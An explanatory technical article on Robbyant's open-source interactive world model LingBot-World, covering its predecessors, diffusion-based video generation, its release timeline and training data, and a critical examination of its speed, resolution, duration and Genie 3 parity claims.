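# LingBot-World: Robbyant's open-source generator of interactive worlds

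## Interactive world models before January 2026

An interactive world model is a neural network that continuously generates video of an environment in response to the actions of a user or a software agent. In a street scene, for example, pressing W moves the view a step forward within a fraction of a second, and pressing an arrow key turns it, although nobody has modelled the street beforehand. Robbyant, the robotics company of China's Ant Group, published its interactive world model, LingBot-World, in January 2026 and designed it to address problems that other teams had already encountered.

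An interactive world model generates each frame from the earlier frames, the latest key press and the patterns it learned from its training videos. The result can look like a video game, but the model has no stored list of objects. A game engine stores the shape, texture and position of every object in a 3D scene and computes each picture from them. A player who walks around a house in a game and comes back finds the same house because its stored coordinates haven't changed.

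*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026), a survey of 200 papers, defines an interactive world model as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The model draws a likely next picture from that distribution instead of solving equations of motion as a physics engine does, so objects sometimes vanish for no reason or collide incorrectly. Other programs usually can't look up where an object is, either. Only six of the survey's 163 implementation papers offered a way to query objects or physical quantities while the model runs. The advantage is that a user can create a world from one photograph or one sentence, without a 3D artist.

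An ordinary video generator also starts from a photograph or a sentence, but the user cannot intervene before it returns the finished clip. Making such a generator interactive takes more than adding keyboard controls because of how these networks produce video.

### How video diffusion works, and what live control changes

Most of the recent models in this history are diffusion models: they turn random noise into video by removing the noise in repeated denoising steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlay*, use a common training recipe. Take a clean video z₀ and pure noise z₁, and blend them in some proportion k between 0 and 1:

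z(k) = (1 − k) z₀ + k z₁

The network receives the blend and the value of k, and training minimises the squared error in its estimate of z₀ − z₁, the direction from noise to video. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise, gets a direction from the network, takes a small step along it, and repeats. Each step requires a full pass through a network with billions of parameters.

Doing this on raw pixels would take far too much computation, so an encoder first compresses the video into latents, and a decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels. *Matrix-game 2.0* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4. Four frames of 352 by 640 pixels become one grid of 44 by 80 positions.

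The denoising network is usually a diffusion transformer (DiT), a stack of blocks built around attention, which lets each position in the latent video take in information from other positions. In an ordinary video generator, attention is bidirectional: every frame can draw on every other, including later ones. For example, if a car leaves the picture on the left at the end of the clip, the opening frames can already show it heading that way. But this means the first frame cannot be ready before the last one, and in a live session the last frame depends on keys the user has not yet pressed. Live generation therefore needs causal attention, in which each frame draws only on itself and earlier frames.

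Most teams compromise by generating video in chunks, which are short groups of frames. A frame can draw on information from its whole chunk and from earlier chunks, but not from later ones. Sun and colleagues use chunks of 16 frames, or two thirds of a second at 24 frames per second. The model reads keyboard input only once per chunk, before generating it, so the chunk length limits how quickly the picture can respond.

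Each new chunk draws on earlier ones, and recomputing attention over all past frames each time would make generation slower as the video grows. A key-value cache stores the attention results for past frames for reuse. Because storage is finite, the cache often has a fixed length and drops its oldest entries. He and colleagues settled on a window of six latent frames, about one second of video. If the player turns away from a tower for longer than that, the cache no longer holds any record of what the tower looked like. Researchers in the field use the term "memory" for the ability to show the tower correctly when the player turns back.

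Errors can also accumulate, a separate problem called drift. If the model renders a wall slightly too bright, that frame becomes input for the next chunk, which may brighten the wall further. Over a long rollout, meaning one continuous run under a sequence of actions, colours can saturate and shapes can dissolve. A model trained only on clean footage has not been trained to continue from its own flawed frames.

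Developers usually speed up a slow model through distillation, which trains a fast student model to reproduce the slow teacher's output. In the form used by the open models discussed below, the student generates video, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce departures from what is probable under the teacher model. The student then needs only three or four denoising steps. Developers often combine this with Self Forcing, a 2025 method that fills a gap in training by making the student continue from its own earlier frames, including their flaws.

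### From a dreamed racetrack to Genie 3

Interactive world models are older than diffusion models. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave them their modern form in *World Models* (2018), building on a design that Schmidhuber had proposed in 1990. In their system, an encoder compressed each game frame into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, took that list and the current action and predicted a probability distribution for the next list. A controller chose the actions. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the controller for a car-racing game had only 867 parameters, because the other two networks had already reduced the pixels to a much smaller input. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was the first controller to pass the game's conventional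 threshold for a solution, an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials.

In their best-known experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside a predicted version of the shooter game Doom, which they called a dream. The controller then worked in the real game without further training. They also published an online demo of the racing dream in which a visitor could override the controller and steer. So a person could already drive through generated frames in 2018, though only on a simple top-down track, and each new game needed a new model.

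Google DeepMind's *Genie*, presented in February 2024, was not limited to one game. The model had 11 billion parameters and learned from unlabelled internet videos, which did not record what the player had pressed. One component learned a small vocabulary of "latent actions" from how frames change, which a user could then use to control a generated scene frame by frame. A scene could start from a photograph or a sketch. The worlds were two-dimensional and advanced at about one frame per second.

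In late 2024, Decart and Etched released Oasis, a live imitation of Minecraft, on the web. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground found a new world when they looked back.

 With nothing but sky in the recent frames, the model had nothing from which to rebuild the landscape.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball et al., 2024) followed on 4 December 2024. It generated three-dimensional scenes from a single image and responded to keyboard and mouse input. The model used latent diffusion with causal attention, and it could redraw parts of a scene that had left the view. Its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The published examples came from the slow, undistilled model, while a distilled version ran in real time at lower quality.

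Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced on 5 August 2025, combined speed with quality. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, reported that it generated worlds from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second, with a few minutes of consistent interaction. They put its visual memory at about one minute, so a player who returned to a courtyard after two minutes might find it changed, even if the session was still coherent. The user could also type an event, such as a change of weather, into a running world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed weak points, including a narrow range of actions and poor modelling of several independent characters at once.

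Google DeepMind gave a small group of academics and creators access to Genie 3, then opened it to paying subscribers through Project Genie in January 2026. It published no weights for the model, so outside researchers who wanted to run or modify an interactive world model in 2025 had to use an open one.

### The open models of late 2025

Three open models matter most as predecessors of LingBot-World. Skywork AI released Matrix-Game 2.0 in August 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Yume 1.5 followed in December (Mao, Li and colleagues, *Yume1.5*, 2025). Tencent's Hunyuan group released HY-World 1.5 on 17 December (*HY-World 1.5* release notes); its video model is Sun and colleagues' WorldPlay. The figures below are the developers' own.

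| Model | Picture | Denoising steps | Speed | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 352 × 640 | 3 | 25 frames per second | one H100 GPU | He and colleagues |
| Yume 1.5 | 540p | 4 | 12 frames per second | one A100 GPU | Mao and colleagues |
| HY-World 1.5 | 720p | 4 | 24 frames per second | eight H800 GPUs | Sun and colleagues |

Matrix-Game 2.0 was fast and small, with 1.8 billion parameters. It took a starting image and the player's inputs, but no text. Its paper advertised minute-long videos, but the measured comparisons used sequences of 597 frames, about 24 seconds. The paper reported that the picture could over-saturate or degrade when the player kept walking forward or tilted the camera up in an unfamiliar kind of scene, and that the model had no explicit memory. Skywork's next report, *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), also says that version 2.0 could not stay stable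 for minutes.

Yume 1.5, a 5-billion-parameter model, specialised in walks through realistic streets and accepted typed descriptions of events as well as keyboard controls. Mao and colleagues trained it on video at 16 frames per second, but it generated only 12 frames per second, so a six-second clip took eight seconds to make. Some vehicles and pedestrians moved backwards, and these errors were worse in dense crowds.

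HY-World 1.5 had the most developed memory of the three. For each new chunk, it searches for earlier frames whose field of view overlaps the current one and feeds them back in. A transformer labels frames by their position in time, and frames with distant labels lose influence, so Sun and colleagues relabelled the retrieved frames as recent. They tested this by sending the camera along a path and back, then comparing the frames from each direction. Their model scored 18.94 decibels on a standard measure of pixel similarity, where higher is better, and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 9.57. The gap is large, but this was Tencent's own test, and "long-term" meant at least 250 frames, or a little over ten seconds at 24 frames per second. The model's videos ran to about 30 seconds. Running it at full speed required eight data-centre GPUs and a good deal of engineering, without which it managed 2.8 frames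 per second.

*Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), Robbyant's technical report on LingBot-World, compares all three models in a table. It rates the duration of Matrix-Game 2.0 and Yume 1.5 as "short", that of HY-World 1.5 as "medium", and the amount of motion in all three as "low". These ratings come from a competitor, and the table includes no measurements to support them. Tencent's table in *WorldPlay* lists Matrix-Game 2.0 as capable of long-horizon generation, which shows how loosely teams used such terms. The duration ratings are consistent with what the models' developers reported, but the motion ratings are harder to check from their papers.

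All three are now out of date. Skywork had reached *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) by October 2026. Tencent took another direction with HY-World 2.0, which produces 3D assets that people can edit and reuse, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*. This is a move back towards the kind of material game engines use.

### Three obstacles

Robbyant's report opens with three difficulties: scarce interactive data, loss of coherence over minutes, and the heavy computation that diffusion requires. A paper by He et al. had opened with nearly the same list five months earlier, so the diagnosis was a common one rather than tailored to Robbyant's product.

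The internet has plenty of footage of people walking through cities to train on, but it doesn't record which key would have produced each movement. Genie inferred the missing actions. Skywork instead made its own footage in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, by having automated characters move through scenes while software logged every input alongside the frames. The team combined 615 hours of this footage with 153 hours of Minecraft and only 85 hours of real-world video. Recording from games gives accurate labels, but the resulting models may learn how games look and move. When Mao and colleagues tested the first Matrix-Game on real-world scenes, it scored 0.271 for following movement instructions, compared with 0.836 for their own model, Yume 1.5. Yume 1.5's training data included real walking videos, with key presses reconstructed from the camera's estimated path. This takes less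 work than staging footage, but any error in the estimated path produces a wrong label.

Drift was hard to fix because storing more past frames, the obvious remedy for forgetting, can make it worse. When He and colleagues enlarged the cache from six latent frames to nine, visual artifacts appeared earlier. Their explanation is that the model relied on the stored frames and treated old flaws as part of the scene, while a shorter cache left it more room to correct them. Training on self-generated frames helped. Mao and colleagues split 30-second videos into six segments and scored the image quality of each. In the last segment, the model scored 0.601 with this training and their compressed history, and 0.542 without them. The test shows an improvement over half a minute but is little evidence of quality over ten minutes.

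Mao and colleagues report that the original Yume needed 572 seconds for a test clip and Yume 1.5 needed 8. In their visual comparison, the older models ran 50 denoising steps and Yume 1.5 ran four, which would account for a speedup of about twelve times. The remaining factor of about six must come from elsewhere, such as more efficient handling of past frames. Removing even one step can make a difference when there are only a few. Matrix-Game 2.0 rose from 21 to 25 frames per second when it went from four steps to three, with almost no change in its quality scores.

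Removing steps speeds up generation, but Mao and colleagues found that it also makes errors accumulate faster, so the video can drift. They attributed the backward-walking pedestrians to the limited capacity of a 5-billion-parameter network, but expected a larger one to be too slow for live use. Robbyant started with a larger network, the 14-billion-parameter open video generator Wan2.2.

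## The release of January 2026 and its headline figures

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, set up Robbyant (Ant Lingbo in Chinese) to work on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. Robbyant was registered at the end of 2024 with capital of 100 million yuan (about $13.7 million), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Ventures Into Humanoid Robots*, which cites the company database Tianyancha. Reuters' *Ant Group enters China's growing humanoid robot industry amid rising tech interest* gives the same date. 爱范儿's *LingBot-World 2.0 实测* (2026), a hands-on review from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the formal founding in February 2025, which may be when the company began operating. By either date, Robbyant was about a year old when it published LingBot-World.

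LingBot-World was the third model that Robbyant announced in one week of January 2026. The first, LingBot-Depth, estimates the distance to objects in a camera image. The second, LingBot-VLA, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A paper on a fourth model, LingBot-VA, followed before the end of the month. Robbyant's *lingbot-va-base* (2026) describes it as a world model for robot control, built on the same Wan family of video generators as LingBot-World. Four people worked on both models.

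In its press release, Robbyant presented LingBot-World as a "digital sandbox" where robots and self-driving cars could learn by trial and error more cheaply than in the real world. That was an ambition in January; the technical report demonstrates a software agent exploring generated scenes, but no robot learning in them.

### What people could download, and when

The press release and the code repository both give 29 January 2026 as the release date. Robbyant released one of three planned checkpoints that day. *LingBot-World* (Robbyant, 2026), the guide that accompanies the code, originally listed the other two as "to be released". A later version of the guide gives their dates.

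| Checkpoint | Weights | Scripts to run it | Control input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World-Base (Cam) | 29 January 2026 | 29 January | camera path |
| LingBot-World-Base (Act) | 2 March 2026 | 10 April | actions |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 2 April 2026 | 7 April | camera path |

The press release described people steering characters and the camera live with a keyboard or mouse. Only the Fast model is quick enough for live control, and its weights came out nine weeks after the announcement.

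Users who downloaded Base (Cam) in January, by contrast, supplied a picture, a text prompt and, if they wanted to control the view, two camera files. One file holds four numbers per frame for the lens, and the other holds a matrix per frame for the camera's position and direction. The program then generated the whole clip, and users could not steer it partway through. The example commands produce 161 frames, or ten seconds of video at 16 frames per second.

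Later releases made the controls more like a game's. For action control, Robbyant added a way to specify key presses in advance, as a string such as "w-10,a-10,d-10". The example command loads the Cam weights and turns on an option whose name, "allow_act2cam", suggests that the program converts the keys into a camera path. The Act checkpoint is still labeled "preview" on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights.

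Even the example command for Fast reads its camera path from a folder before generating 81 frames, about five seconds of video. Robbyant's demonstration videos show Fast responding to a user in real time, but the guide includes no command for starting such a session. To run one, a developer apparently has to write the code that turns key presses into camera positions as they happen.

### What "open-source" covers

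Robbyant released LingBot-World's weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, and its inference code, which runs the network to generate video. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially, provided they keep the licence and notices.

Robbyant doesn't appear to have published LingBot-World's training code or training data, which are part of what someone would need to rebuild the model, as they would need source code to rebuild conventional software. For their paper *SolarWM*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked the official pages and repositories of 18 other interactive world models on 18 August 2026. They found public weights and inference code for LingBot-World, but no training code, data or exact training recipe. They had a reason to draw attention to such gaps because they were promoting their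 own fully open system. Still, Robbyant's guide has no training instructions, and inclusionAI's *LingBot-World*, an Ant Group collection page on Hugging Face, lists four model packages and no dataset. Robbyant's own Hugging Face listing does include its datasets for two robot models, LingBot-VLA and LingBot-VA.

Outsiders can run LingBot-World, adapt it and build products on it. One outside developer has already made a compressed version for machines with less memory. But outsiders cannot look through the training videos or repeat the training to check which part of it produced which ability.

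The caption to the comparison table in Robbyant's technical report calls LingBot-World "the only high-capability model that is fully open-sourced". "Fully" is too strong, because the release did not include training code or data. Huang and colleagues found public training code for two of the predecessors in that table, Yume and Tencent's HY-World 1.5, although the weights for HY-World 1.5 were incomplete or temporarily unavailable when they looked. LingBot-World was still more open than Genie 3, and its weights were more complete than those of HY-World 1.5.

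### Sixteen frames per second

*Advancing Open-source World Models*, Robbyant's technical report, gives a speed of 16 frames per second for LingBot-World-Fast, generating 480p video on "one GPU node". A node is a single server, usually with several GPUs, and the example commands are written for eight. The report says the model needs enterprise-grade hardware but doesn't name the type of GPU. Speed depends heavily on the type, so readers can't tell from the report exactly what machine would reproduce the result.

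LingBot-World's video plays at 16 frames per second, based on Robbyant's guide, which equates 961 frames with one minute. The model also generates 16 frames per second, so it produces a second of video in about a second, which is what "real-time" means here. Films run at 24 frames per second, and Google gives the same figure for Genie 3, so LingBot-World's motion looks somewhat less smooth.

Latency, rather than frame rate, determines how quickly the picture responds to the user. It is the delay between a key press and the first frame that shows its effect, and Robbyant puts it at under one second. At 16 frames per second, up to 16 frames could go by before a turn begins. Such a delay would hardly matter on a stroll through a temple courtyard, but it would be a nuisance when steering a car around a bend.

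The headline of the press release included the phrase "Millisecond-Level Real-Time Interaction", while the text repeated the figure of under one second. These descriptions are compatible only because any delay under a second can be expressed in milliseconds. Robbyant published no average or worst-case delay.

### 720p

The 720p figure comes from the comparison table in the technical report. These are four of its six columns:

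| | HY-World 1.5 | Mirage 2 | Genie 3 | LingBot-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation horizon | Medium | Long | Long | Long |
| Dynamic degree | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Resolution | 720p | 480p | 720p | 720p |
| Real-time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-source | yes | no | no | yes |

"Generation horizon" is the length of video the model can sustain, and "dynamic degree" is the amount of motion in it. Mirage 2 is another closed model.

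The 720p and real-time entries in the last column describe different versions of LingBot-World. Base generates 720p clips, and Fast runs in real time. Together, the entries suggest that the model runs in real time at 720p, but the report gives a speed only for 480p. Robbyant's guide lists 720p as a supported resolution for Fast, but it gives no speed and includes an example command only for 480p.

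In Robbyant's commands, 480p means 480 by 832 pixels and 720p means 720 by 1,280, which is 2.3 times as many pixels. Attention compares positions in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of positions, so 720p requires about 5.3 times as many comparisons for the same number of frames. A server that barely reaches 16 frames per second at 480p would fall well short of that at 720p. For HY-World 1.5 and Genie 3, the developers did report 24 frames per second at 720p, so the same two entries in their columns represent a stronger result.

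The resolution row is also imprecise for other models. It lists both Matrix-Game 2.0 and Yume 1.5 at 480p, but their developers reported 352 by 640 pixels and 540p, respectively. The table is better read as a rough comparison of products than as a set of specifications.

### Ten minutes

In its press release, Robbyant promised "up to nearly 10 minutes of continuous, stable, and lossless video generation". "Lossless" presumably means that the picture doesn't visibly deteriorate. The word's usual technical meaning, an exact copy of an original, cannot apply because a generated video has no original.

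The evidence in the technical report is a figure with still frames from a long video and a statement that the model can sustain an environment for up to ten minutes without significant degradation. Robbyant doesn't report how many such videos it tried to make or how many stayed coherent. The longest clips in the main training stage lasted 60 seconds, so a stable ten-minute video would be an impressive extrapolation, but it would also be the best case. In the same report, Robbyant lists drift among the model's limitations and calls the coherent length "insufficient for extended gameplay". On the *LingBot-World* project page, Robbyant advertises "ultra-long" generation "without degrading", but acknowledges further down that scenes often lose their structure over extended durations.

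It isn't clear which checkpoint made the ten-minute video. The report labels some sample pictures as the work of Base or Fast, but credits the video only to "our model". Fast is a natural candidate because it generates video chunk by chunk and can in principle continue indefinitely. Base normally generates all frames of a clip together, and ten minutes at 16 frames per second is about 9,600 frames, ten times as many as in the one-minute clips that the guide already reserves for machines with plenty of memory. However, Robbyant also trained Base to continue existing videos, so Base could have made the video in pieces.

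The January material doesn't establish that a person could play for ten minutes at 16 frames per second. If Base made the ten-minute video, the two figures come from different models. If Fast made it, they could describe the same run, but Robbyant doesn't say whether anyone was steering at the time. Ben's Bites' *LingBot-World*, a newsletter entry, lists "10-minute video generation" and "16 FPS real-time interactivity" side by side without conditions, and many readers would take them as one capability. When Robbyant (2026) announced version 2.0 in July, it described the first version's stable generation more modestly, as "minutes-level".

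### Project Genie's one-minute limit

Google opened Project Genie, its web app for Genie 3, on the same day, 29 January. It was initially open to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). The plan cost $250 a month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels at up to 24 frames per second. Google later extended access to every country where it sells the plan (Google, *Get started with Project Genie*).

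A subscriber could type a description or upload an image, check a preview, choose a first- or third-person view and then explore for up to 60 seconds. Rivas and colleagues warned that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond, and Gizmodo's *Google's Project Genie Is Not for You* noted complaints about lag. The app also lacked Genie 3's feature for triggering events by typing. Robbyant advertised the same feature for LingBot-World, but each command it published accepts only one prompt, before the video starts.

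Google chose the 60-second limit for a service, so comparing it with Robbyant's ten minutes doesn't show that LingBot-World lasts ten times as long. Every customer's session occupies expensive hardware, and Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* reports Google DeepMind's explanation that each session needs dedicated computing capacity. The review in 爱范儿 blames the model instead, arguing that Genie 3's design makes longer sessions ever more expensive and the collapse of the picture unavoidable. Cost probably matters, but Google had already reported a few minutes of consistent interaction for Genie 3, so the cap doesn't mark the point where the model breaks down.

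Ten minutes, on the other hand, is the longest result that Robbyant chose to show. The model managed it at least once, whereas Google's cap applies to every session. The closer comparison is with the "few minutes" that Google reported for Genie 3 itself. LingBot-World's figure is still longer, but it rests on one selected video. LingBot-World had no session limit because users ran it on their own machines. The model was free, but running it required something like an eight-GPU server, whereas Project Genie subscribers needed only a browser.

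### The claim of parity with Genie 3

On the day of the release, KrASIA's *Robbyant releases LingBot-World model* reported that, according to the company, LingBot-World had "benchmark performance comparable to Google's Genie 3". KrASIA named no benchmark, and the technical report has none with scores for both models. Its only table of measurements covers Yume 1.5 and HY-World 1.5. The English press release doesn't mention Genie 3, but in the caption distributed with it through AFP, Ant Group (2026) claims that LingBot-World "leads the industry" in generation duration and dynamic content, among other things.

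The report compares LingBot-World with Genie 3 only in a table of labels. LingBot-World matches Genie 3 in every row except motion and openness, where it is ahead. The lead in openness is real, but for motion Robbyant rates its own model "High" and Genie 3 "Medium" without defining either word or giving a measurement for Genie 3. The duration label "Long" is also imprecise, since it covers both Google's few minutes and Robbyant's ten. The table has no row for memory, image quality or how accurately the model follows the controls, which a player would notice first.

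Robbyant made one direct visual comparison with Genie 3. It downloaded Genie 3 videos, used the program ViPE to estimate how the camera had moved in them, and had LingBot-World-Base generate new videos along the same paths. The guide includes two examples, titled "fly" and "ship". Viewers can compare how these scenes look, but Base had as much time as it needed, whereas Genie 3 generates video live. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of the quality of Fast, the model people would play with. In June, an outside benchmark, *WorldRoamBench* (2026), tested Fast and Genie 3 on the same tasks.

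## How the model learned to follow actions and hold a scene together

Robbyant built LingBot-World-Base from Wan2.2, an open video generator that could animate a photograph for a few seconds but took no directions from a player. The team first trained this generator on longer and more varied video so that a scene would hold together for up to a minute, then added layers that respond to the camera path and the player's key presses. Both steps needed footage with the right kinds of movement and labels, so the team worked on the data before starting either.

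### Three sources of video

According to *Advancing Open-source World Models*, Robbyant added variety with general video, searching its own collections and open repositories for clips in which the camera explores a place on foot, by bicycle or from a vehicle. Some clips show the view of a person or an animal, and others follow the subject from outside. The clips show what many real places look like, but they contain no record of any controls.

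For game recordings, Robbyant's capture software saved the picture together with the player's key presses and the camera's position. It also hid on-screen displays, which the model would otherwise have learned to draw. Precise timestamps matter because if the key log ran a quarter of a second late, the model would learn from 16-frame-per-second video that the view starts turning four frames before the player presses a key.

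The team gave players a list of things to record. The players roamed freely, walked from buildings into the street, circled landmarks, picked up items, opened doors and fought. They also walked backwards and stood still while crowds or traffic moved past, which ordinary footage seldom shows. A clip of a motionless player on a busy street is useful because it shows cars moving without any camera movement, which separates the two kinds of change.

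The third source was Unreal Engine, the commercial game engine that Skywork had also used. Robbyant's program picks a sensible starting point in a 3D scene, generates a camera path, checks the path for collisions, and renders the video. Because the program places the camera, it can export the camera's exact position and direction for every frame. It can also produce as many unusual paths as the team wants, whereas real footage is mostly forward movement.

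### Why the camera keeps coming back

Many of these paths return to places the camera has already shown. Players recorded closed loops and round trips. In Unreal Engine, the program sent the camera around rectangles, spun it through several full turns, and moved it between random points, turning it to look back along the way. Robbyant also imported paths from physical devices and kept the shake of the handheld camera. In these paths, people scanned a room repeatedly or went back to an object.

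In a video that only moves forward, a model can forget the doorway behind the camera without raising its training error, because no later frame shows it. If the camera follows a loop that brings the doorway back into view, drawing a different one raises the error, and the model can reduce that error by using information from the earlier frames. A full turn on the spot is easier, since a stationary doorway should look almost the same when it reappears. After a walk around the block, the doorway may appear from a new angle, so copying the old picture isn't enough.

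### Finding the camera in ordinary video

Robbyant discarded clips that were too short or too low in resolution and cut the rest into segments. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, then rated the segments' brightness, sharpness and amount of motion. The general videos lacked camera positions, so Robbyant estimated them with a program that Li, Tucker and colleagues introduced in *MegaSaM* (2024).

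The program relies on parallax, the way nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways. It starts with a guess at the depth of each part of the picture and the camera's position. A neural network then finds where points from one frame appear in another and estimates how reliable each match is. The program also calculates where those points should have appeared if its current guesses were right. It adjusts the depths, camera positions and focal length to reduce the difference between the calculated and matched positions, giving reliable matches more weight, and repeats the process.

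A pedestrian can upset this calculation, because a person walking left may make it look as if the camera moved right. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network to detect moving objects, and the program gives those objects less weight. A camera that turns without changing position produces no parallax, so for such footage the program uses depth estimates from networks that judge distance from a single image. Li and colleagues trained their system only on synthetic video, yet it estimated camera paths more accurately than earlier methods did on both synthetic and real footage.

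These annotations are still estimates, and Robbyant calls them "pseudo-labels". They describe only the camera. In a clip that follows a cyclist, for example, the program recovers the camera's path, not the cyclist's steering.

### Three captions for one courtyard

A vision-language model wrote three kinds of caption for each clip. Robbyant illustrates them with a walk through an East Asian temple courtyard:

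| Caption | What it describes | In the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The setting and the whole route | The camera approaches painted screens, pans left to a statue, goes on to red doors and eventually returns to the screens |
| Scene-static | The setting without the route | Stone walls, painted screens, red doors with golden studs, a statue and soft light |
| Dense temporal | Events in short intervals | Seconds 0–5: approach the screens; seconds 5–10: pan left |

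The scene-static caption describes only the scenery, so the model has to learn movement from the control signal. If the caption also mentioned a pan to the left, the model could predict the pan from the words and learn less about what the control signal means. A model that depended on such words would follow the keys poorly, because a player who types a description of a courtyard hasn't yet decided where to walk.

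The separation isn't perfect even in Robbyant's example, where the scene-static caption mentions someone "wandering" through the courtyard, though it gives no direction. Users can also bring the conflict back through their prompts. In one example command from Robbyant's guide, the prompt describes a castle that "approaches steadily", but the list of key presses ends with S. That key conventionally means moving backwards, which is the opposite of the movement in the prompt.

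Robbyant doesn't explain in its technical report which captions it used at which stage. Narrative captions would have been useful early on, before the model had any layers for controls, because only the text could then specify where the camera was going. Scene-static captions would have suited the later training on actions, so Robbyant may have divided them this way.

### What the training tries to maximise

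Robbyant sums up the task in one expression:

max over θ of E[ log p_θ( x_{t:t+L} | x_{<t}, a_{t:t+L} ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x_t is the video frame at time t, an array of numbers for its height, width and colour channels.
- x_{<t} is the history, meaning all frames before time t.
- x_{t:t+L} is the stretch of video to predict, and L, which is at least 1, sets how far ahead it reaches.
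- a_{t:t+L} is the sequence of control signals over the same stretch.
- θ is the set of network weights that training adjusts.
- p_θ is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the frames before the bar, given the information after it.
- E is the average over the training examples.

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities over many examples into a sum, which is easier to optimise. In the courtyard, x_{<t} might end in front of the painted screens, with a leftward pan as the next action. Training then raises the probability of the frames the camera recorded during the pan, which show the column, the lanterns and the statue. A different action from the same spot should make different frames probable.

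For Base, Robbyant sets t to 0, so the model generates a whole clip at once using bidirectional attention. The expression leaves out the text prompt and the starting image, which the model also receives. The control signals cover the entire clip, so Base needs the full camera path in advance. Robbyant later adapted the model to causal attention to make Fast. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained version 2.0 causally from the start, as described in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*.

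A diffusion model doesn't normally calculate this probability during training, and instead learns from the denoising error as a practical substitute. Robbyant doesn't publish the exact loss for Base, but NVIDIA's *Wan 2.2 T2V-A14B* classifies a sibling of the starting model as a flow-matching model. As described earlier, such a model learns to estimate the direction from noise to clean video.

### Wan2.2 and its two experts

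Robbyant started from the image-to-video version of Wan2.2, which Alibaba's Wan team released on 28 July 2025. The model had already learned a great deal about how things look and move, and Robbyant chose it because it produced detailed and coherent clips. *Wan* (2025) describes the original design, a diffusion transformer. According to *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*, Wan-AI's page for the text-to-video version, the team trained Wan2.2 on 83.2% more videos and 65.6% more images than its predecessor. Robbyant still had to make the clips longer and add the controls.

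Wan2.2 splits denoising between two networks, or "experts". At the start, the latent video is almost pure noise, and the high-noise expert determines the broad layout. Once the noise falls below a threshold, the low-noise expert takes over and refines the details. In the courtyard, the high-noise expert would establish where the doors and columns stand and how the view moves past them, and the low-noise expert would add the golden studs and the cracks in the stone.

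Each expert has about 14 billion parameters. Robbyant gives the total as 28 billion, while Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* gives 27 billion for the same design. The difference is probably rounding. Wan2.2 selects an expert by noise level alone, and that expert processes the entire video at that step. This is simpler than the "mixture of experts" in language models, which usually sends different words to different parts of a network.

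Only one expert runs at a time, so each denoising step takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. Each expert's weights occupy about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Robbyant says that GPU memory use is also about the same as an ordinary model's, but this is true only if the software moves the idle expert off the GPU, an option that Wan-AI's commands include.

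To test the design, the Wan team compared four combinations: the older Wan2.1 alone, Wan2.1 with a new high-noise expert, Wan2.1 with a new low-noise expert, and both new experts together. The last had the lowest error on held-out video, which supports using both new experts. But the new experts had also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the work. It also doesn't measure whether a scene such as a courtyard stays the same for a minute, which was Robbyant's goal.

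### From five seconds to a minute

Robbyant first trained the model on five-second clips to broaden the range of scenes it could generate, then lengthened the clips in stages to 60 seconds. Five seconds is rarely long enough for the camera to leave the temple doors, visit the statue and come back. A 60-second clip can show the whole trip, so during training the bidirectional attention can connect the doors at the end with the doors at the beginning.

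The model has no dedicated memory module to store the doors. It gets information about them from the other frames it is processing, which together form its context. Robbyant describes this memory as "emergent", meaning that it developed through training on long videos. Longer clips gave the model a chance to learn to use its context, but they don't guarantee that it will find the right details every time.

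Training on long videos also takes much more computation. A minute of video has 12 times as many frames as five seconds, so full attention compares about 144 times as many pairs of positions at the same resolution. Robbyant used two methods to fit the training into GPU memory. One divides the model's parameters, along with the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter, among many GPUs. The other divides the video, so each GPU processes part of the sequence. The GPUs exchange information during attention, so the opening of a clip can still influence its end.

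### More practice at high noise

As the clips grew longer, Robbyant also raised a setting called the flow shift, which makes the model practise more often on very noisy video. A common form of the shift replaces the noise level k, which runs from 0 for clean video to 1 for pure noise, with a higher value:

k′ = s k / (1 + (s − 1) k)

If s is 1, the noise level doesn't change, but if s is 5, a level of 0.5 becomes about 0.83. Robbyant doesn't publish its values of s or confirm this exact formula, but NVIDIA's default settings for the text-to-video version of Wan2.2 can be used to illustrate the possible effect. In those settings, the high-noise expert handles levels above 0.875. If values of k are evenly distributed, 12.5% of the examples fall in that range when s is 1, about 42% when s is 5, and about 59% when s is 10.

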